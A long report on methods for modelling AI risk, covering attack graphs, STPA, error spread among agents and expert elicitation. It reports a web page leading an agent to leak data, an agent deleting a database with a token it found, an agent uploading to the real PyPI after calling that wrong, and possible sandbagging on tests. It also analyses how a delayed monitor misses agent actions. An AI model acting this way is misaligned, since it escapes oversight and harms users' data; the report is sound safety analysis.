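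All three rows average two successes per 100 tries, so multiplying attempts by the chance of success, as the models by Murray and colleagues do, gives the right average for each. That may be enough for ransomware, where each success is a new victim, but not for the contracts, because the first leak does nearly all the damage.

Real agents probably fall between the extremes. Randomness in the model's output moves them closer to the first row, while lasting differences between systems, such as the model version or the company's instructions, move them closer to the last. Attackers can also reword a failed attempt, which may be more likely to succeed than repeating it.

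Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend running each test case several times and counting it as a success for the attacker if any run works. This is closer to what an attacker cares about, but the result is hard to interpret without the number of runs. If each run independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in five runs and 64% in fifty. They also advise resetting the agent between runs, which keeps one run from influencing the next but leaves out how earlier attempts may affect later ones in a real attack. A failed attempt might leave text in the agent's memory that makes the next one easier, or it might alert the staff.

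Alarms can matter a great deal here. Suppose every try has its own 2% chance, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good. However many tries the attacker is prepared to make, the chance of ever succeeding is:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%

Without the alarm, it would approach 100%. MulVAL assumes that an attacker never loses capabilities already gained, which rules out this effect, so a graph for an agent needs a way to represent being caught.

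Some attack steps succeed so often that an attacker rarely needs to repeat them. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a malicious web page could get an agent to leak private data while summarising the page. The page succeeded in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the agent's visible answer missed 95% of the leaks. The agent used one small model with few instructions and was given the private data directly, so the rate is weak evidence about stronger or better-protected systems. The comparison of defences is more useful. Wording added to the agent's instructions gave limited protection, while network controls, such as a list of permitted destinations, worked considerably better. In an attack graph, the added wording lowers the probability that a step succeeds, while the list can remove the step.

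### Free text, changing permissions and size

MulVAL needs a scanner to compare a machine's software with a catalogue of known flaws. No such catalogue exists for the sentences an agent will obey, and one could never be complete. An analyst therefore has to replace countless wordings with one broad step, "the assistant obeys", whose probability depends on the attacker's skill and changes with each new model.

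MulVAL lets an administrator invent a flaw in a program and see what an attacker could do with it, which suits this problem better than the tool's catalogue does. The tool can repeat this for every program on the network to check whether any single unknown flaw would be enough. Ou and colleagues report that this took 12 seconds for 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, and 273 seconds for every pair of flaws. A company can analyze its agents the same way, by assuming that each one will obey any instruction that reaches it and examining what could happen as a result. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that operators make this assumption.

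A company that assumes the worst about every agent should expect many false alarms. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws and counted any access as a success, MulVAL flagged every machine that the teams took over, but also the vast majority of those they didn't.

Attack graphs can also miss routes because agents can acquire new permissions while they work. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. A graph based on the permissions the agent was meant to have would have shown no route to the database. Analysts can reduce this problem by listing every credential an agent could read, not just those it was given, and by redrawing the graph whenever the agent's tools change. Neither step helps much if the agent can install tools or create accounts during a task.

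These changes also make the graph grow. Thirty permissions that can each be on or off have more than a billion combinations. If permissions only accumulate, a tool like MulVAL needs to track just 30 facts, but that shortcut fails if an agent's credentials expire or staff sometimes wipe its memory. Even with the shortcut, MulVAL found almost 500,000 routes through the 199 machines in the Swedish test, too many for anyone to read.

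Dehghantanha and Homayoun see this growth as a main obstacle to proving that an agent's plans are safe, especially in long tasks. They describe one approach that leaves the model out of the proof. The model may propose anything, but a separate, predictable program carries out the actions and enforces rules such as "no external email without approval". The graph then needs to cover only the actions that program allows, which are far fewer than those a model might propose.

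## What do models built on chains of events miss?

Fault trees, Bayesian networks and attack graphs usually present an accident as a chain of events in which parts fail or an attacker succeeds. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that this leaves out a growing share of accidents. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she points out that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and are based on the assumption that accidents begin when a component fails. Software doesn't wear out like a valve, and it usually causes losses by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous.

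### Accidents in which nothing breaks

NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The handbook also describes a rental company that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On Washington State ferries, the device disabled every one of these cars during the crossing, and the ferries were stuck until tow trucks arrived.

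The same can happen with safeguards. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. An automatic system had closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the plant's exhaust gas system, but this also trapped gas in the reactor, and the pressure rose. Leveson notes that the protective devices all worked as designed.

AI systems have accidents like this too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend less on healthcare than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

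Suppose the company with the office assistant requires a person to approve every message to an outside address. A manager asks the assistant to email a contract to a colleague, which needs no approval because the address is internal. The colleague is on leave and has set all mail to forward to an outside contractor. The contract reaches an outsider even though the assistant, the approval rule and the forwarding rule all work correctly and no attacker is involved.

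Adding up the risks of separate parts gives the right answer only under certain conditions. Leveson and Thomas list several: the parts must behave the same together as they do alone, they must not be subject to feedback loops, and analysts must be able to examine their interactions two at a time.

### Perrow's normal accidents

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that designers and operators don't expect, and when a system is also tightly coupled, each event follows the last so quickly that people have little chance to step in. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards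 may not help, since each one adds more interactions.

Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow to criticise organisations that multiply their components' failure probabilities, then ignore the result because it is tiny. These probabilities often come from the manufacturer and tend to assume proper maintenance, which may not happen.

But Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that disasters usually come from interactions nobody could have foreseen. They argue that in cases such as the Challenger space shuttle disaster, people knew about the hazard and the organisation failed to act. The Moerdijk explosion partly supports them. The plant's staff believed that the reactor's catalyst could not react with the liquid used to warm it, because tests had once shown this. The catalyst's composition had since changed, and the new version had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites. If the interactions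 are unforeseeable, the main remedy is a simpler or slower system, but if somebody already knows about them, better analysis methods could help, provided that managers act on the results.

### How STPA works

Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, gives instructions to something and receives feedback from it. The controller decides what to do using its own picture of the situation. Accidents can happen when that picture is wrong, even if every part is reliable. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for such cases in four steps:

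1. **Losses and hazards.** Analysts list the outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. They then list the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. **Control structure.** They draw who or what controls each part of the system, with the instructions that go down and the feedback that comes back.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each instruction, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for the wrong length of time.
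4. **Causal scenarios.** They work out why a controller might do this, or why a correct instruction might have no effect.

In the office assistant example, the loss is an outsider receiving customers' contracts. One hazard is that the assistant holds confidential text while a stranger is directing it. The security team controls the assistant by setting its permissions and suspending its tools, and receives alarms and logs as feedback. The table shows the last two steps for one instruction, "suspend the assistant's tools".

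| How it could be unsafe | Example | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The assistant keeps running during a leak | The alarm goes to the product team, which can't suspend anything |
| Giving it does harm | The assistant stops while staff are using it to warn customers | The security team can't see which tasks are under way |
| Wrong time | The suspension comes after the contracts have gone | A manager has to agree first |
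| Wrong length | The team restores the tools while the malicious email is still in the mailbox | Nobody has the job of removing it |

None of these reasons is a broken part, and the company's fault tree would probably include none of them. OpenAI made a mistake like the one in the last row when it resumed testing on 7 July after fixing Artifactory. The next day, agents had a new message board running.

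### What analysts found when they applied it to AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for this setup. Using STPA, Mylius found causes that the sketch had not made explicit. For example, security staff might detect an attempt to steal data but delay the shutdown because research leaders want the work finished and the staff lack the authority to overrule them. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could find such causes, and the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison is little evidence of how STPA would perform against a thorough analysis done another way.

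In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an AI coding agent inside a typical frontier laboratory, which they reconstructed from public documents. They combined STPA with two related methods, one of which checks whether a published plan assigns every safety task to someone. They found that the documents name a person who can expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. A laboratory may well have such a person without saying so publicly.

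The STPA part drew attention to stop commands that arrive too late. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring system reviews the actions of internal coding agents after a 30-minute delay. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents took 7,677 actions on the busiest day, an average of about 160 every half hour. With that delay, a monitor that recognised every dangerous action could still have been too slow to prevent much of the damage.

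The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks at how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into an accident. Carlucci and colleagues used it to describe several ways in which good safeguards could weaken:

- Staff under pressure to work faster grant exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to find anything, and review more code in the same time. All the safeguards get weaker together.
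- The company switches to a new model overnight, while its monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- The agent writes code and tests, staff accept them, and the agent then reads them as a guide for its next task. Over months, its mistakes become part of the standard that staff use to judge its work.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and checks whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently.

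Shared pressure matters because it can weaken several safeguards at once. If three independent safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, the chance that all three miss an attack is 0.1%. If one safeguard's miss rate rises to 20%, that chance doubles to 0.2%. If all three miss rates rise to 20%, it increases eightfold to 0.8%, although an audit of any one safeguard would find only a moderate decline.

Carlucci and colleagues did not observe any laboratory at work, so they can't say whether these patterns occur. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are trying to do their jobs, which would be wrong for an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

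*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) adds some experimental support for looking at the whole system. It traces agents' failures more to the repeated cycle of planning, acting and observing than to isolated errors by the model. An agent may write that an action is wrong and then take it, because nothing connects its judgement to its use of tools. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be wrong, and later uploaded it. A test that grades only what a model writes could pass Mythos 5 for that statement despite the upload.

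### No probabilities, and a disputed record

STPA is a worst-case method and gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that a probability makes sense only for random events, and that software and human decisions are not random in the required way. This argument is less convincing for language models, whose output is usually partly random and whose failure rates testers can measure, at least for a given set of inputs. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because public documents lack the data, and any estimates would have looked more reliable than they were.

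A company may therefore end up with 60 unsafe control actions, enough money to fix ten, and little guidance on which to choose. A 2023 guide from VTT, a Finnish research centre, adds a "risk priority number" to pick out the most critical results. This makes the list easier to use, but scoring each entry separately can create the same problems as a risk register.

The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is promising but limited. In 2018 Leveson and Thomas wrote that in every comparison it had found everything the older methods did, and more. Leveson was more cautious in a 2026 article, writing that there have been very few scientific comparisons and that the published ones have weaknesses. She highlights one from a fertiliser plant, where experts using an older method, the hazard and operability study, recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen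 fire. A separate STPA team, which knew nothing about the fire, found the flaw with less than half the people and time. The result is striking, but it comes from one plant, and Leveson developed STPA.

Cost could also be an obstacle for AI companies because their systems change often. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to help with STPA, and applies STPA to that tool. One hazard was that a report could be emailed before anyone had resolved its errors. Automation may make the analysis cheaper, but someone still has to check the results.

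### When attackers and defenders respond

Leveson (2004) noted in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* that traditional methods also assume that a design stays the same and that causes run in one direction. Feedback breaks both assumptions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) mentions two simple pricing programs that raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $24 million in 2011 because each kept adjusting its price to the other's. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 30% more. Each round then multiplies the price by about 1.29 (0.99 × 1.3), so a $100 book passes $24 million in about 50 rounds. Either rule would be harmless if the other seller kept its price fixed.

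Attackers respond to defenses as well. In the attack graph for the office assistant, hidden instructions had a 40% chance of arriving by email and a 10% chance of arriving in a supplier's document. Suppose a new filter cuts the chance of their arriving by email to 10%.

| Situation | Chance of a way in | Chance the contracts get out |
|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 46% | 12.0% |
| After it, if attackers carry on as before | 19% | 4.9% |
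| After it, if attackers turn to documents, raising that figure to 30% | 37% | 9.6% |

In a graph that treats attackers' habits as fixed, the filter would appear to remove almost 60% of the risk, when it removes about 20%. The filter may still be worth having, but the company should reconsider its document handling at the same time.

One way to include such responses is to give the Bayesian network a copy of every node for each month, as already described for loops. The result, called a dynamic Bayesian network, can need many more probabilities. The assistant's three-node network needs five. If each node can also depend on the state of all three nodes in the previous month, the tables for a typical month need 40, and the first month needs another five. The company could leave out most of the extra arrows, but it would have to know which ones don't matter. Jackson and colleagues conclude that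 current methods can't handle the number of variables and changing interactions that AI risks involve.

Agent-based simulation starts from behaviour instead of probabilities. The modeler gives each simulated attacker, company or AI agent rules, such as "try the easiest route" or "fix a weakness after a break-in", then lets them interact many times and counts the outcomes. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach to studying groups of AI agents, by producing a collective problem from simple interactions and looking for the thresholds at which it appears.

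A simulation can reveal an outcome that nobody put into a list of failures, but exploring its possible settings takes many runs. Six uncertain rules with three plausible settings each give 729 combinations, and running each one 100 times takes 72,900 simulations. The result shows only that the chosen rules are enough to cause the problem. Other rules might cause it too, and real agents might not follow any of these rules.

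### One false claim in a team of agents

Researchers can also run experiments on real AI agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for making agents work together. They planted one false claim in a team and recorded, round by round, which agents adopted it. They counted an agent as adopting the claim if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the output rejected it.

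They then fitted a model with two numbers for each team shape: p, the chance that a message from an agent holding the claim persuades its reader, and r, the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. If s is the chance that an agent holds the claim now, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the chances for the agents whose messages it reads, then:

chance of being persuaded = 1 − (1 − p × s₁) × (1 − p × s₂) × …

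chance of holding it next round = (1 − r) × s + (1 − s) × chance of being persuaded

The first line is the noisy-OR formula again, with colleagues in place of causes.

| Shape of the team | Persuaded by one message (p) | Dropped per round (r) | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages pass through a central agent | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Layers that pass work along | 92% | 0.5% | 92% |
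| Layers with sideways links | 85% | 2% | 82% |
| Decentralised, with many direct links | 37% | 2.5% | 98% |

A single message was least persuasive in the decentralised teams, yet the false claim reached almost everyone in them. An agent has a 37% chance of adopting the claim if it reads messages from one colleague who holds it, and a 75% chance if it reads messages from three. Agents in every kind of team rarely dropped the claim after adopting it, so testing how often one agent believes one false message would be a poor guide to how many agents end up believing it.

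In the same model, a small error tends to grow when p × ρ is greater than r, where ρ (the spectral radius) measures how strongly the links reinforce one another. If five agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 4, and with the decentralised figures p × ρ is 1.48 while r is 0.025. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, so this test gives no warning of growth, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

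These experiments measure how errors spread, not how often they arise. The formula also assumes that messages from fellow agents persuade an agent independently of one another, which is doubtful if one weakness makes the agent believe all of them. Xie and colleagues limited the damage with a program that traced each claim to its origin and intervened when necessary. It prevented the false claim from taking hold by the end in at least 89% of runs.

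*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats this kind of spread as a network effect, one of its seven risk factors. Larger and denser networks expose more agents to an error, faster ones leave people less time to notice it, and agents that delegate tasks can pass it on with the work. Hammond and colleagues add that the factors can trigger one another. For example, a conflict might begin because two agents have different information, escalate because their interactions are unstable, and remain unresolved because neither can make a promise the other trusts.

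Some collective harms happen without any error. Many German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017 onwards. According to the report, this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. Each algorithm made money for its station, as intended, but at drivers' expense.

### Harm that builds up slowly

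Higher fuel prices have no moment of failure that an analyst could put at the top of a fault tree. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar point about much larger harms in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk comes from a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. An accumulative risk comes from smaller harms, usually called ethical or social, that build up until they pass a critical threshold. An analyst who estimated each harm separately could miss the catastrophe even if every estimate were correct.

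Suppose, for example, that staff grant the office assistant one extra permission each month and never remove any. No permission is dangerous alone, but each pair has an independent 0.1% chance of opening a route to the contracts.

| Months | Extra permissions | Pairs | Chance that at least one pair opens a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 12 | 12 | 66 | 6.4% |
| 24 | 24 | 276 | 24% |

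The risk grows much faster than the number of permissions, and a reviewer who considered only the newest request would find nothing wrong with it.

Nobody knows which harms combine in a society or where the threshold lies. Accumulative risk is therefore hard to estimate and hard to rule out, since almost any social harm could be a step towards a catastrophe. People who build chain models generally don't claim to cover this kind of risk. SaferAI's published estimates concern specific types of cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues, four of whom work at SaferAI, leave labour displacement outside the scope of their research agenda and suggest only that some of their questions about method may apply to it.

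### Why keep the chains?

Defenders of chain models can reply that Leveson's examples are hard to foresee but easy to add to a model. Once somebody has noticed that a colleague's mailbox forwards to a contractor, an analyst can put "message forwarded outside" in a fault tree and give it a probability, like any other event. On this view, the weakness is mainly in how analysts search for events. This reply works for the forwarded contract and the Moerdijk reactor, but not for the textbook prices or the slow spread of permissions, where the order and number of interactions matter.

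Chain models are also still good at finding bottlenecks. Isolating Anthropic's tests from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents, regardless of what the AI models treated as true or how the organisation was run. An analyst can see that without a theory of the whole system. A company with a week to act may be better off closing one such route than mapping every controller.

Neither side asks for one method to replace the rest. Leveson says STPA extends the older assumptions rather than discarding them. Touzet and colleagues list STPA and fault trees as ways to build scenarios, and Bayesian networks as one way to estimate how likely those scenarios are. They also want developers to update their risk models as new incidents and test results come in.

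One problem found with STPA is that staff might suspend the office assistant too late. The company could add this possibility to its event tree, where an email with hidden instructions had a 2.6% chance of leading to a leak. If practice drills show that staff suspend the assistant in time in half of such cases, the chance of a leak falls to 1.3%. If letting the security team act without a manager's agreement raises that share to 90%, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

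## Where do the probabilities come from, and can the models be checked?

The probabilities for the office assistant were invented. A real company would need tests, incident records or experts to estimate, for example, how often misuse of the assistant's tools leads to exfiltration.

| Source | How it could supply the figure | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Testers make the assistant misuse its tools and count how often data gets out | Attackers who behave differently from the testers |
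| Incident records | Investigators count how many real cases of misuse ended in exfiltration | Cases that stopped early and never became public |
| Expert judgment | Specialists estimate the figure, even for a situation nobody has seen | Anything the specialists don't know |

Tests are the most direct source of a conditional probability, because the tester can make the first event happen and then watch for the second. Most published tests of AI models instead measure whether a model can complete a task. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modeling. They describe benchmarks as evidence that an ability exists, but not of how often anyone would use it or how much harm would follow. Participants also worried about under-reported results and about models recognising when they are being tested.

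Incident records describe real attackers but often don't show what part AI played. Public lists of software flaws typically omit AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. Attacks carried out without AI are also becoming harder to identify, so records may soon have no baseline for measuring how much AI adds. Researchers would then have to recruit people and compare those who use AI with those who don't.

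Experts can fill these gaps with estimates, but those estimates aren't fully independent of the incident data. Workshop participants noted that experts struggle to give informed estimates without tests or incidents to calibrate on. A misleading incident report could therefore affect a model twice, once as data and once through the estimates of experts who had read it.

### Why links are harder to estimate than single risks

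A model with n uncertain numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be correlated, so five numbers form ten pairs and ten form 45. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that the numbers are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

Each link also has less data behind it. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 working days, and the assistant misused its tools on 20 of them. The estimated rate of misuse is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 1% and 3%. If data leaked on 8 of those 20 days, the estimated probability of a leak given misuse is 40%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%, because only the 20 days with misuse can be used to estimate it.

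The estimates also have to be consistent with one another. If risk A has a correlation of 0.9 with risk B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with risk C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. An expert who considers each pair separately can easily give three correlations that cannot all be true.

Some modelers leave links out for these reasons. The workshop report warns that modeling links can add new numbers so uncertain that the links are no longer worth including. Murray and colleagues decided against copulas, formulas that combine separate probabilities into a joint one without changing any of them, because they wanted to keep their cyberattack models simple.

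However, leaving out a link sets its strength to zero, which is also an estimate. In the earlier beta-factor example, three safeguards each failed 10% of the time. If an engineer knew only that between 1% and 50% of those failures had a common cause, the chance of all three failing would be between 0.2% and 5%. This range is wide, but it excludes the 0.1% expected if the safeguards failed independently.

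### Asking experts about dependence

*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the main ways to ask an expert how strongly two quantities are linked. For example, the two quantities could be the number of malicious emails a company receives in a year and the amount of data it loses.

| Method | Question | Answer if there is no link |
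|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | If emails are above their median, what is the chance that losses are too? | 50% |
| Joint probability | What is the chance that both are above their medians? | 25% |
| Concordance | Of two companies, one receives more emails. What is the chance that it also loses more data? | 50% |
| Correlation | How strong is the link, from −1 to 1? | 0 |
| Verbal scale | How strong is the link, from "very strong negative" to "very strong positive"? | The middle option |

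*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking people how strongly two quantities are related, using two experiments. Asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate answers, and people found it easier than the alternatives. Experience with the quantities, training in the method, and averaging one person's answers to several kinds of question each helped somewhat.

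This result is awkward for risk modelers, because event trees and Bayesian networks need conditional probabilities. In the same research, conditional probabilities came fourth of the six methods for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency, Werner and colleagues report. Joint probabilities were the least accurate. Analysts can convert a correlation, ρ, into the first kind of answer in the table:

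P(losses above median | emails above median) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula, with the arcsine in radians, converts a correlation of 0.5 into a conditional probability of 67%. But it assumes that the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, which may be badly wrong for rare disasters.

The evidence for asking people directly for correlations is also mixed. Other researchers concluded that even trained statisticians find correlations hard to judge. In a test with 14 experts on air pollution in Alabama, the three most accurate had given correlations directly, but conditional probabilities did better on average across the two versions of the task. The six-method comparison used MBA students, who judged pairs such as height and weight, or share prices. It is hard to know how well these findings apply to AI failures, which few people have seen.

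People often confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. In the assistant's network, a jailbreak leads to exfiltration about 20% of the time, but about 80% of exfiltrations follow a jailbreak. An expert who has studied many leaks could easily give the second number when asked for the first.

Analysts of human error at nuclear plants have long used a simpler method, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published in 1983. The analyst chooses a word for how strongly one error depends on another, and a formula turns the word into a conditional probability:

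P(B|A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1)

K is 0 for complete dependence, 1 for high, 6 for medium and 19 for low. Suppose the assistant's outgoing check misses 10% of attacks overall.

| Dependence on the incoming filter | Chance the check misses what the filter missed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Low | 14.5% |
| Medium | 23% |
| High | 55% |
| Complete | 100% |

The values of K are conventions, and nobody has measured them for AI safeguards. Still, an analyst who uses this scale has to consider every link and explicitly choose "none" to rule one out.

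### AI models as the experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasoning, then revise their estimates. Three rounds typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). A US assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts over several years.

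Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace the experts. They formed a panel from five copies of a model and gave each a different background, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. In one test, they hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from other agents' scores. Predictions by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores was off by 12 to 20 points.

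They also repeated earlier studies that had used human experts. In a study of whether AI would help criminals develop malware, two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by only 5.0. The AI panels were less reliable on open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers. In SaferAI's cyberattack study, the simulated experts also gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts but often much lower quantities. The gap in total risk grew as the AI in the scenario became more capable.

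Odd estimates from AI panels are also cheap to investigate, whereas a company could seldom afford to reconvene a human panel to do so. In one ransomware question, both AI panels gave much smaller ransoms than the humans had. Their written reasoning showed that most panel members had multiplied the usual payment by the 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question was about the payment alone. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

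The AI panels were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A risk model that used those ranges directly would give overly precise results.

The panels were also less varied than their job titles suggest. In a study of ransomware, different personas on one model gave first estimates 2.4 points apart, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After discussion, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. The standard formula for averaging n equally good estimates whose errors have correlation r gives their worth in independent estimates:

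n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between errors in one model's repeated answers to mathematics and science questions. If that figure applied here, five personas would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts.

None of these tests required the AI panels to estimate how strongly two risks are linked, so the tests offer little evidence about whether AI can do this.

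The deeper worry is that using AI models as experts may be circular. Jackson and colleagues point out that these models share their underlying design with the systems whose risk they estimate. If models tend to overlook one of their own weaknesses, the model making the estimate may overlook it too. More capable models might also recognise that an answer will affect how companies or regulators treat AI, and skew it. A model that deliberately did badly on a capability test could then also give a low estimate of the danger, and the two results would seem to confirm each other.

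Consistency checks don't show whether the estimates are accurate. Murray and colleagues described the same AI to their estimator using its results on two different benchmarks, and the answers were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. An estimator with a steady bias would also pass that test. Comparison with human experts is stronger evidence, but the experts often disagree, and policymakers may trust them more even where the AI estimator is as accurate.

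### What happened to the nuclear estimates

Nuclear power has the longest record of comparing such models with events. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's use of fault and event trees but found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

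The study's treatment of common causes was one weak point. When analysts didn't know how strongly two failures were linked, they calculated the joint probability as if the failures were independent and again as if they were fully dependent. They then took the geometric mean of the two results, though nothing about the equipment justified that choice. For two failures with a 1% chance each, the limits are 0.01% and 1%, and the mean is 0.1%.

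Later accidents are evidence against the prediction, but the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how the analyst treats meltdowns with a common cause. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years would imply about 0.7 core melts. The usual count is five, with one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If the five were independent, the chance of at least that many at the predicted rate would be about 0.1%. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting them as a single accident leaves three, and the chance of at least three is about 4%.

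The study also covered only two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. US plants alone have had one core melt in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 20%, so the US record barely tests the estimate. Even after half a century, there have been too few severe accidents to check such a prediction precisely.

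Near misses provide more data. Since 1979 the commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has estimated how close real events at US plants came to damaging a core. Analysts enter the actual failures into the plant's risk model. They give the remaining safeguards their usual chances of failing, even if those safeguards worked that day, and calculate the probability of core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The programme put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

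The company with the office assistant could score its near misses in the same way. Suppose a malicious email gets past the filter and the assistant obeys it, but the outgoing check blocks the reply. This near miss scores 54%, which is the check's chance of missing such an attack in the earlier event tree. An analyst who assumed that the filter and check were independent would score it 9.75%, and would count ten such cases as equivalent to about one leak instead of five.

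The scores depend on the model, but the company can also use the underlying record to test the model. If the check blocked 19 of 20 attacks that had already passed the filter, the 54% estimate would almost certainly be too high. The company can learn this without many leaks if it logs the attempts the check stops.

### A correlation that hid the danger

Experience in finance shows that including dependence in a model is not enough. Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold the payments in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbed the first losses. The highest lost money only if many borrowers defaulted, so its safety depended largely on whether defaults tended to happen together.

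To estimate this for securities built from mortgages and other debts, many analysts used a Gaussian copula, which David X. Li had applied to credit risk in 2000. In its simplest form, each borrower has a score:

score = √ρ × shared factor + √(1 − ρ) × borrower's own factor

Both factors are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a cutoff, which the analyst sets to match the borrower's own chance of default. Analysts often used a single correlation, ρ, for every pair of borrowers in the pool. The table shows the effect of ρ in an invented, very large pool where each borrower has a 5% chance of default.

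| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that more than 20% of borrowers default |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 2.3% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% |

The average default rate is 5% in every row, but the risk to a tranche that starts losing money at a 20% default rate varies almost 400-fold. Analysts had drawn much of their evidence from years when US house prices were rising and waves of defaults were rare, which made the correlation between defaults look low.

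Even with the correct correlation, a Gaussian copula could underestimate the chance of mass defaults, because the normal distribution makes extreme clusters rare. Suppose that in one period out of 100, house prices collapse everywhere and half of all borrowers default, and that about 4.5% default otherwise. Each borrower then has a 5% chance of default overall. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of about 0.16 matches both that figure and the chance that any two borrowers default together. But it gives a 0.02% chance that more than 40% of the pool defaults, when the true chance is 1%.

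House prices then fell across the country. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had given its top-rated collateralised debt obligations, complex securities of this kind, a 0.12% chance of failing within five years. About 28% of them failed. The copula wasn't the only reason. Lenders had also lowered their standards, so the default rates assumed for individual loans were too low, and the sellers of the securities paid the rating agencies.

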